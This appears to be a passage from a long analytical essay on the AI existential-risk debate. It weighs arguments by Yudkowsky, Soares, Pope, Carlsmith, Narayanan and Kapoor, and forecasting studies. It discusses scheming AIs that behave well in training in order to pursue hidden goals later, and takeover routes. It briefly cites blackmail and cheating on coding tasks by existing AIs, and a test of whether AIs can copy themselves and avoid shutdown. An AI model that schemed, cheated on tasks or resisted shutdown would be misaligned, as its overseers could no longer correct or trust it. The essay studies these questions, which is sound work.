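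Yudkowsky and Soares also invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. They expect that the AI in such a story will be unrealistically easy to align, contrary to their Chapter 4, or unrealistically powerless, contrary to Chapter 6. Refuting Chapter 4 should therefore affect their belief a lot, and refuting the details of Sable's plan hardly at all. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, the primary argument in Chapter 4 is an analogy with human evolution.

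### Evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. They think training will go wrong in a similar way. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters so that it does better on its training tasks. The resulting AI may do well on those tasks without having the goals its developers intended.

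The analogy between evolution and AI training could be evidence that training will go wrong, or just a way to explain how it might. Yudkowsky has used it as evidence. *AGI Ruin* calls evolution "our one data point" for an optimization process that produced general intelligence. It says that people's failure to pursue reproductive fitness is what happened "in the only case we know about", and adds that there seem to be deep theoretical reasons to expect the same again. Yudkowsky therefore can't fairly say that evolution was only an illustration, though he could say he also had theoretical reasons.

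In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues against a related use of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often point out that humans became vastly more capable in a short time by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes that jump to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, and natural selection passes on only slight changes in genes. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Culture let humans pass some of this learning on to their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable amount of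 lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other car makers can learn almost nothing from this because they would never build cars that way. He concludes that forecasters shouldn't cite evolution as evidence for a sharp left turn, or even as an "illustrative example". He still accepts that AI could improve very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research.

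He argues separately, about goals, that people in the Stone Age and people today had the same kind of brain, but each person learned from scratch in a different environment. So modern people who eat ice cream are like a second AI trained on different data, rather than a single AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, everyone would find that reassuring about AI. It concludes that what actually happened must be at least somewhat worrying. It also argues that AIs doing AI research would resemble humans passing on culture, which Pope says caused the jump in human abilities.

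The counterfactual shows that evolution is some evidence, but not how much. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on whether training will give a superintelligent AI badly wrong goals. The human case would raise her to 80% if she were sure that evolution and training were alike in the relevant way, and leave her at 50% if she were sure they weren't. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that they are alike, she should end up at about 58%. Pope's explanation makes it less likely that they are alike, and he seems right that this removes much of the evidence. But his claim that none is left is too strong unless his explanation is certain.

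Christiano thinks animal breeding is closer to AI training than evolution is, since breeders deliberately select the traits they want. He would expect humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction to stay friendly even if their abilities went well beyond those of present humans. A MIRI staff member, speaking for himself, replied that selection produces unexpected results in traits that nobody checks. For example, tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, and pugs have trouble breathing, though no breeder wanted that. *The evolution argument sucks* instead challenges the premise, suggesting that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because people's other interests helped the population grow.

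Yudkowsky set a criticism aside in a different way in his exchange with Pope. In 2023 Pope published a long response to a podcast in which Yudkowsky had used evolution as a central example. Yudkowsky asked for the strongest point, then said it was odd to criticize an unscripted podcast for beginners and that Pope should pick an item from the list *AGI Ruin* instead. Preferring the careful version is reasonable when it makes a different argument, but the list's sixteenth item uses evolution in the same way, and Pope had published a criticism of that item months earlier.

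### Counting the ways to go wrong

A counting argument is the claim that an AI will probably have bad goals because there are many more bad goals than good ones. Joe Carlsmith used one in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its real goals later. Only a few goals would lead an AI to value good behavior for its own sake, but an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well to survive training.

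In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (February 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope showed that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that has learned to label 1,000 pictures as cats or dogs could label 100 new ones in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. All of these fit the pictures it has already seen, but only one is entirely correct. If training picked one at random, the network would get about half of the new pictures right. Real networks usually do far better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others, especially simple ones.

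This refutes any argument that treats every possible goal as equally likely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that a proper counting argument weights each possibility by how readily training would find it, and that goals that lead to scheming might be simple too. Carlsmith's report had already separated a strict version of the argument from a "hazy" one and preferred the hazy one, so he can fairly say that he didn't rely on the strict version. The hazy version holds that many kinds of goal lead to scheming and nobody knows how training selects among them, so scheming warrants a substantial probability. But it offers little basis for deciding what that probability should be.

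*AGI Ruin* claims that the first solutions training finds will have the wrong goals. This is a claim about how training searches, so the argument doesn't rely on a bare count either. But the evidence is again human evolution, which makes the argument only as good as that analogy and the theory behind it.

Grace disputes a related idea, that human values are such a small target that any miss would be disastrous. Yudkowsky once argued that leaving a single value such as boredom out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would ruin a face, but AIs that generate faces almost never do that. People forget noses when they draw from memory, and might forget boredom when they write down a list of values. An AI that learns from examples makes different and usually smaller mistakes. She admits that this offers no reassurance if training produces an AI that only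 pretends to share people's values.

The MIRI staff member who wrote about tigers also drew a set of odd shapes that all pass the same test, to show that an AI could pass its tests while being nothing like what its developers wanted. One critic said this counting argument ignored training's tendency to find simple solutions. He argued that the question is whether the simplest solution that fits the data has bad goals. The staff member thought the tendency towards simplicity was real but too weak to solve the problem. Yet the critic agreed that everyone will quite probably die, and had given MIRI $1,000. The counting argument wasn't load-bearing for him, so rejecting it didn't make him less worried.

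### Carlsmith's six premises

Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), as an example of Open Philanthropy's low estimates. The report divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table shows what the overall risk would be if that row's premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

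| Premise | Probability | Overall risk if certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
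| Some AIs in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The overall risk is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. If the probability of the third premise rises from 40% to 80%, the risk doubles to about 10%. If that probability falls to 10%, the risk falls to 1.3%.

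Every premise in this calculation is load-bearing, because the product is zero if any one of them is false. This makes the report much easier to criticize than a story about one of many possible routes to catastrophe. A critic who disproves a single premise refutes the whole estimate, and a critic who only doubts a premise can lower its probability and see how much the estimate changes.

It is less clear whether Carlsmith's own belief depended on the multiplication. In May 2022 he added a note to the report's abstract saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises. He could have raised the third and fifth from 40% to about 56% each, doubled just one of them, or simply decided that 5% felt too low. In a 2023 essay he wrote that seeing advanced AI up close had made the danger feel more real to him, and that he should have been able to predict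 much of this change. This suggests that his confidence had depended partly on something other than the six premises.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates like Carlsmith's tend to be too low, a mistake he calls the multiple stage fallacy. For example, in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each about a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%, but Trump won. Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake because they don't adjust enough for the fact that earlier stages have already succeeded, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a stage. Soares made the same criticism in his review of Carlsmith's report.

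Treating premises as independent can make a big difference to the estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and that each of three premises is 80% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each premise is then 45% likely overall, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 9%. But all three premises are true 51% of the time if alignment is hard and almost never if it is easy, so the correct figure is about 26%. Someone who learns that the first premise is true should become much more confident that alignment is hard, and therefore that the other two are true.

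Carlsmith avoided this mistake in setting up the calculation by asking how likely each premise is given the earlier ones, but he may still have made it in choosing the numbers. Nobody can tell from a figure of 40% whether he had fully imagined a world in which the four earlier premises were true.

Avoiding high probabilities also has a large effect on the estimate. If all six premises were 90% likely, the risk would be 53%. But Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether the premises are that likely, so naming the fallacy doesn't show who is right.

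Skipped stages probably matter less here. Suppose careless companies still cause a catastrophe in 5% of the cases where the first two premises are true and the third is false. Those cases have a probability of about 31%, so this would add 1.6 percentage points and bring the total to 6.7%. Carlsmith's figure was also an estimate for one route by one date, so people misrepresent it when they quote it as his estimate of all the risk from AI.

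The charge also applies in the other direction. Someone who expects doom could list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that survival is only 26% likely. The same bias would then make the risk look too high. To test whether the division into stages is driving her answer, an author can estimate the chances of catastrophe and survival separately and see whether they add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one set of numbers doesn't reflect what she believes.

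### The complaint that there is no standard argument

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, think critics can't win this kind of dispute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that "there is no standard argument to respond to", so they chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a canonical text. They complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is a story. The chapter that explains why AI will have the wrong goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on a fictional AI called Mink, but cites almost no research.

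They are partly right that there is no standard argument. Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* by admitting that he had failed several times to write a well-organized list of reasons. Readers all wanted him to address different points first, and some were angry when he didn't. Ngo counted six separate arguments in 2019, which also suggests that there was no standard one. But Grace had set out what she took to be the basic case in three premises: superhuman AIs will probably have goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and AIs with bad goals will probably get control of the future. Carlsmith's six premises were available even earlier. So there were standard versions to refute, but refuting any one of them would not have changed everyone's mind.

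Barnett and Erdil also find it suspicious that people reach the same conclusion by so many different arguments, whereas economists mostly give the same few reasons for opposing tariffs. One reply was that economists have far more data on tariffs than anyone has on superintelligence, so researchers in a new field can be expected to disagree about mechanisms. Another point in the same reply was that the sceptics disagree too. Some expect alignment to be easy, while others expect it to be hard but think people can control AI anyway. One would expect many arguments for a belief whether it was overdetermined or rationalized, so the number of arguments isn't evidence of which it is.

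Barnett and colleagues' more serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They argue that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against them, yet Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this evidence because developers train AIs to seem friendly. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues say, a coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, since most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people trust coworkers based on what they know about other humans, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent AI.

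Several readers replied that a logical argument can be good without experiments. If an AI will behave well until it can get away with misbehaving, tests on weaker AIs won't show the problem. *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published before ChatGPT came out, already says that many of the worst problems won't appear at safe levels of ability, so he didn't invent this defense to explain away friendly chatbots.

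But the defense has a consequence that the book doesn't fully acknowledge. Its online appendix lists six cases of bad behaviour by existing AIs, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, and says they look just like what its theory predicts. Suppose such incidents are 60% likely if the theory is true and 40% likely if the rival theory, that AIs are easy to make nice, is true. Seeing them then multiplies the odds in favour of the book's theory by 1.5, and not seeing them would have multiplied the odds by two-thirds. So if the book counts bad behaviour by today's AIs as evidence for its theory, it also has to count good behaviour as evidence against it, even if both are weak evidence.

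Barnett and colleagues say that the six incidents don't support the theory because blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human behaviours rather than alien ones, and because they are rare. They set aside the stranger things that AIs do in response to adversarial prompts, since they don't expect future AIs to face such prompts. That leaves little that an existing AI could do to change their minds, other than plotting to kill people. One reader thought it didn't matter whether AIs have alien motives, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

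Barnett and colleagues' criticism of the evolution analogy is a better test of the book, because its authors say they rely on that analogy. Natural selection can affect only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter that determines an AI's behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child, who will very probably come to condemn lending money at interest if everyone around them does. *AGI Ruin* had anticipated the point about genes and dismissed it in a parenthesis as something people would come up with to rationalize their doubts. To keep the belief without the analogy, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to set out the theoretical reasons in enough detail for critics to examine them separately.

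## What sceptics did when their cited evidence was overtaken

Barnett and colleagues complained that almost nothing an existing AI could do would count against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers can also ask people who expect slow progress or low risk what would count against their view. Many sceptics have had to answer in public, because they cited things AI couldn't do, and by 2026 it could do a lot of them.

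Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* quotes an influential 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne on which jobs computers might take over. They assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could write rules for, and deep learning proved that assumption wrong over the following decade.

A sceptic whose cited evidence is overtaken may change her mind. If she doesn't, it matters whether she already had other reasons for her view or looked for them afterwards.

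### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most people can do this without practice. Chollet argued that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns something new, and that skill at a familiar task is weak evidence of it because developers can produce that skill with enough training data.

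Language models' scores seemed to support Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% on the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That June, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because everyone was now working on language models.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet announced the result himself and called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He had long said that AI would have to search for a solution to each new problem instead of recalling old ones, and he thought o3 did this by trying out chains of reasoning. So he could still say that making language models bigger wasn't enough. But he no longer thought the companies were stuck, and in 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from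 about ten years to about five, because AI could now adapt to unfamiliar problems.

The puzzles, or at least the inability they measured, therefore seem to have been load-bearing for Chollet's timelines. They mattered less to Patel, who was moving the other way. His main concern was that people pick up small improvements as they work, and he saw no easy way to give AI that ability. The two men were watching the same systems but had different cruxes, and Vox cited them as an example of well-informed people reaching contradictory conclusions about the pace of progress.

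Chollet also wrote in December 2024 that o3 wasn't AGI and that a harder set of puzzles was on the way. He committed himself in advance, so this was less like moving the goalposts than it looks. He predicted that the new set might cut o3's score to below 30%, and when it came out in 2025, o3 scored about 3%. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

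Under that rule, how long each test lasts is evidence about when AGI will arrive. The original puzzles lasted five years. AIs had largely solved both later sets by late 2026, in much less time, which by Chollet's own standard is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

### Marcus and the mistakes of language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks won't produce general intelligence unless developers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. He often cites the networks' mistakes as evidence. In 2020, for example, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

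Newer models stopped making many of the mistakes Marcus had listed, and he published new lists. In 2022 Scott Alexander pointed out the pattern and predicted that bigger models would stop making the latest mistakes too. Marcus replied that the individual mistakes mattered only as signs that the models had no reliable understanding of the world. If so, the mistakes were illustrations, and fixing them one at a time would not have changed his mind.

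Marcus also made a testable forecast that scaling up would disappoint. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were unimpressed, and he called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* quoted him and said critics like him seemed increasingly moderate. A companion post on Cal Newport's website, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, noted that Marcus had been predicting such an outcome.

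Anyone who concluded that progress was about to stall was wrong, because the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic began two months later.

Marcus can still defend his older claim. In July 2025 he wrote that the new models o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run code, which is a form of symbol manipulation. He had recommended such hybrids years earlier, so this wasn't a new argument. But the claim is about how powerful AI will work. It gives little reason to expect powerful AI to be far off, since companies can add whatever tools they find useful.

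### A critic whose case doesn't depend on what AI can do

In 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 what someone armed only with sticks should do when chased by a bear, and its answers were useless. GPT-2 also couldn't add three and five, but any current chatbot can handle both tasks.

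Bender has not softened her position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. That August, *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney 2026) still called chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Bender and Muldowney wrote that their critique concerns problems in the systems at large, the companies behind them, and governments increasingly in those companies' thrall.

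A better chatbot doesn't refute any of that. GPT-2's answers only illustrated her philosophical argument about meaning, and her objections to the industry have separate grounds. Her view survived because it didn't depend on those answers, but for the same reason it isn't evidence that AI will improve slowly. People who cite her as evidence of slow progress are relying on GPT-2's answers, which AI has since overtaken.

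### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and predict that it will transform the economy over decades. The pace is limited by how fast new methods can be turned into products, and then by how fast people and organizations can learn to use those products and reorganize their work.

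For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only once their owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines. AI faces similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because nobody could safely let them practise everywhere at once.

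Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They also discussed what might limit that progress, such as researchers crowding around a few popular ideas, but first said that its speed wasn't directly relevant to AI's impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI's effect on real software engineering in 2025 was hard to measure but appeared modest. This was reasonable at the time, but by August 2026 Kokotajlo thought AI was doubling programmers' speed. If the modest effect had been load-bearing for Narayanan and Kapoor, they should now expect much faster change.

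Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor denied that their argument depended on AI capabilities stalling while the evidence still seemed to favour them. GPT-5's poor reception brought a surge of interest in their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* used their label to discuss users' disappointment. In September 2025, they responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people drawn to the essay by this disappointment might not have understood its thesis. They expected slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because impacts would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly. They wrote that a disappointing model shouldn't win them supporters and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't lose them any.

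Most authors would say this after a breakthrough, but Narayanan and Kapoor said it when the news favoured their view and they risked losing supporters. That is good evidence that their economic forecast didn't depend on limits on capability.

### The capability limit they do need

The guide explains that their case for low risk doesn't overlap much with the economic case, and that a reader can accept either without the other. They argue that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, using methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutoffs. In the April essay they say this is much easier if AI systems "will not be meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance". Their case for low risk therefore depends a good deal on a claim about capabilities.

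In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes.

AI has since caught up on forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, had an average error score of 0.081 on the ForecastBench benchmark. The best model listed, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, about 25% worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that Nate Silver had recently guessed AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen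 guessed one or two.

By July 2026, the institute was reporting that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events. That month, *The AI superforecasters are here* reported that an AI had come third, behind two humans, in a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, and called the result a dead heat.

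These results count heavily against Silver's guess but hardly at all against Narayanan and Kapoor. They would expect parity, because if humans are near the limit, AI should catch up and then stop. Results from the next few years will be more informative. The comparison is shaky because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions, and the institute has to extrapolate. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, calls for a proper head-to-head competition. If AI wins one by a wide margin, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about a prediction that their view of risk partly depends on.

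The April essay leaves some room for reinterpretation, because it says it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting. If AI beats people mainly because its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time and theirs don't, the authors could say that this wasn't the kind of superiority they meant. It would have been better to fix a margin in advance.

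### What they said in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study what slows AI's effects on society. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to "continue improving quickly". They still think human and organizational change will determine how quickly it affects society, and they link to the April 2025 essay in support. The fast progress since that essay didn't require them to replace its argument.

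Their attitude to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates AI research, has changed more. In 2025 their essay barely mentioned it, which surprised Scott Alexander. They explained in the guide that it wasn't a crux for them, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By November 2026, measuring progress towards it was first on their research agenda.

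The footnote and the main text are consistent if self-improvement would lower their confidence in slow change without reversing their view. A reader might be 80% confident in slow change and think self-improvement is three times as likely if change will be fast as if it will be slow. Learning that self-improvement has happened should then lower that reader's confidence to 57%, a large drop for something that isn't a crux.

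The November essay also says there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is a test by Kapoor and others, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, gave an AI agent six days to answer each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

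The two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a *Nature* news report, reports scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a plausible literature review. But it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, overrated its own work, and left much of its time and computing budget unused.

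Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Other experts told *Nature* that tighter guidance might have fixed some of the problems. But separate work supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AIs to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the AIs had never seen. The AIs' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement.

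AI does better on shorter tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, though they fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area. METR reports that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, which is consistent with this because AI can speed up researchers a lot without being able to replace them.

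### How fast AI is spreading

Rapid adoption would most weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case, but they dispute that it is happening. They point out that people can have access to AI and hardly use it. For almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Among American doctors, 11% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023 and 12% did in 2024.

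They did change their minds about one thing, which was why so many people feel that AI is arriving unusually fast. They had blamed a cognitive bias, but in the guide they write, "We now realize that we were wrong." Their new explanation is that new features now reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them, whereas the price of a computer used to delay that decision for years. They concluded that this makes adoption only slightly faster, though it feels much faster.

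Revenue is a better measure than the number of users, because it partly reflects how much people use a product. At the growth rate that the AI Futures Project extrapolated, the leading AI companies' revenue would pass $1 trillion before the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor should expect growth to slow well before then, as the companies run out of customers, such as programmers, who can adopt AI without reorganizing much. If growth doesn't slow, their central argument would be seriously weakened, even if AI does badly at open-ended research.

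### Other support or a replacement

Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor have already retreated. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, contrasts the new label with the title of their 2024 bestseller, *AI Snake Oil*, and notes that calling AI normal is, at least rhetorically, a very different move. Narayanan and Kapoor say the earlier project was about AI's present and near-term effects, while this one looks further ahead. That seems fair, because a product can be useless today and its successors still matter in 20 years. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that their essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence about the speed of adoption.

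A belief that still has other support looks different from one whose lost arguments keep getting replaced. Suppose a sceptic is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that progress will be slow, and her confidence rests on five independent facts about what AI can't do, each of which doubles her odds. If AI learns to do all five things and nothing else changes, her odds should fall to 1 to 8, or 11% confidence. If she is still at 80%, she must have found new arguments that together raise her odds 32-fold, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they exactly offset what she had lost.

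New failures are also easy to find. Until AI can do everything people can, a determined critic can always name something it can't do, whether AGI is three years away or fifty. One more example found this way therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. How hard the example was to find is more informative, and Chollet's rule takes this into account.

The sceptic's position can shift in this way without anyone noticing. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the 2025 essay, remarks that slow timelines "ain't what they used to be". By autumn 2026 much of the argument was about self-improvement, which Naam (2026) also targets in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Some of this shift is healthy, since there is no point in arguing about whether AI can reach certain exam scores once it has reached them all. But each time a sceptic abandons an argument, she should become somewhat less confident,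 unless she can show that she had been relying on the new argument all along.

Narayanan and Kapoor can show this for slow adoption, which was central to the case they made in their April 2025 essay. They can partly show it for open-ended tasks, because the same essay warned that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. That warning could become an excuse, since whatever AI masters next will probably be something researchers have learned to measure. Kapoor and colleagues have made it harder to use as an excuse by promising to repeat their research test regularly with better models. If the original authors give an agent high marks, and Kapoor and colleagues then name some other missing ability without becoming less confident in slow change, readers can hold them to their own footnote.

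## What experiments show about arguments and changed beliefs

Narayanan and Kapoor chose their own tests of whether they are wrong. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people on both sides of the AI risk debate to look for such tests together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the specialists. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

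### Eight weeks of argument

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the sceptics' median rose by about a fifth and the worried group's fell by a quarter, so both changes were small.

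Even the five-point fall mostly wasn't due to the sceptics' arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover without a catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

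Scholars in other fields don't often convert each other this way either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked 29 scholars who had done joint research with an intellectual opponent whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding of the other side's arguments doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics' arguments for their own side included the claims that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The worried participants listed nearly the same points when asked for the sceptics' best arguments, and the sceptics described the worried side's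 arguments about as well. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on the best four. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if they saw this demonstrated, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if years passed without a demonstration. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage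 points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

### What a question is worth

The institute also developed a method called conditional trees for finding such questions. An expert names an event that would change her forecast a lot, estimates the risk if it happens and if it doesn't, and then looks for further events that would matter in each case. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and produced 75 questions.

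A question's value of information is how much, on average, its answer would change someone's belief. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, each about a person who thinks an event is 20% likely. The last column shows this value, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible change by its probability and adding the results.

| Person | Risk now | Risk if the event happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average change |
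|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 7.5 points |
| Sceptical | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.9 points |

The sceptic had little room to move, so her change looks tiny. To compare people fairly, the institute also measures how much of each person's uncertainty a question would remove. The worried person's 25% belief has an entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of 0.81 bits. Learning whether the event happened would reduce this to 0.77 bits on average, a drop of about 5%. The same calculation gives about 9% for the sceptic. At least half the participants in each group had some question this informative.

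According to the institute's summary of the conditional trees study, the method's questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This comparison used the judgments of only eight superforecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened ten of the questions to the public.

But a question can be informative to both people and still be unlikely to bring their views closer. Suppose the two people in the table had the same event in mind. They are 24 points apart now, and would be about 3 points apart if the event happened and about 29 if it didn't. The event is 20% likely, so the average gap afterwards is still about 24 points.

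The same holds for other numbers, because anyone whose probabilities are consistent already believes the average of what she would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Two people can therefore expect an event's outcome to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely the event is, although it might happen to do so even if they agree. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments in the institute's earlier tournament, which means many of the obvious questions were unlikely to settle their dispute.

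Very low forecasts also limit how much movement to expect. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate above 1%, because that chance alone would put her current estimate above 0.1%.

### The 2022 tournament and its forecasts

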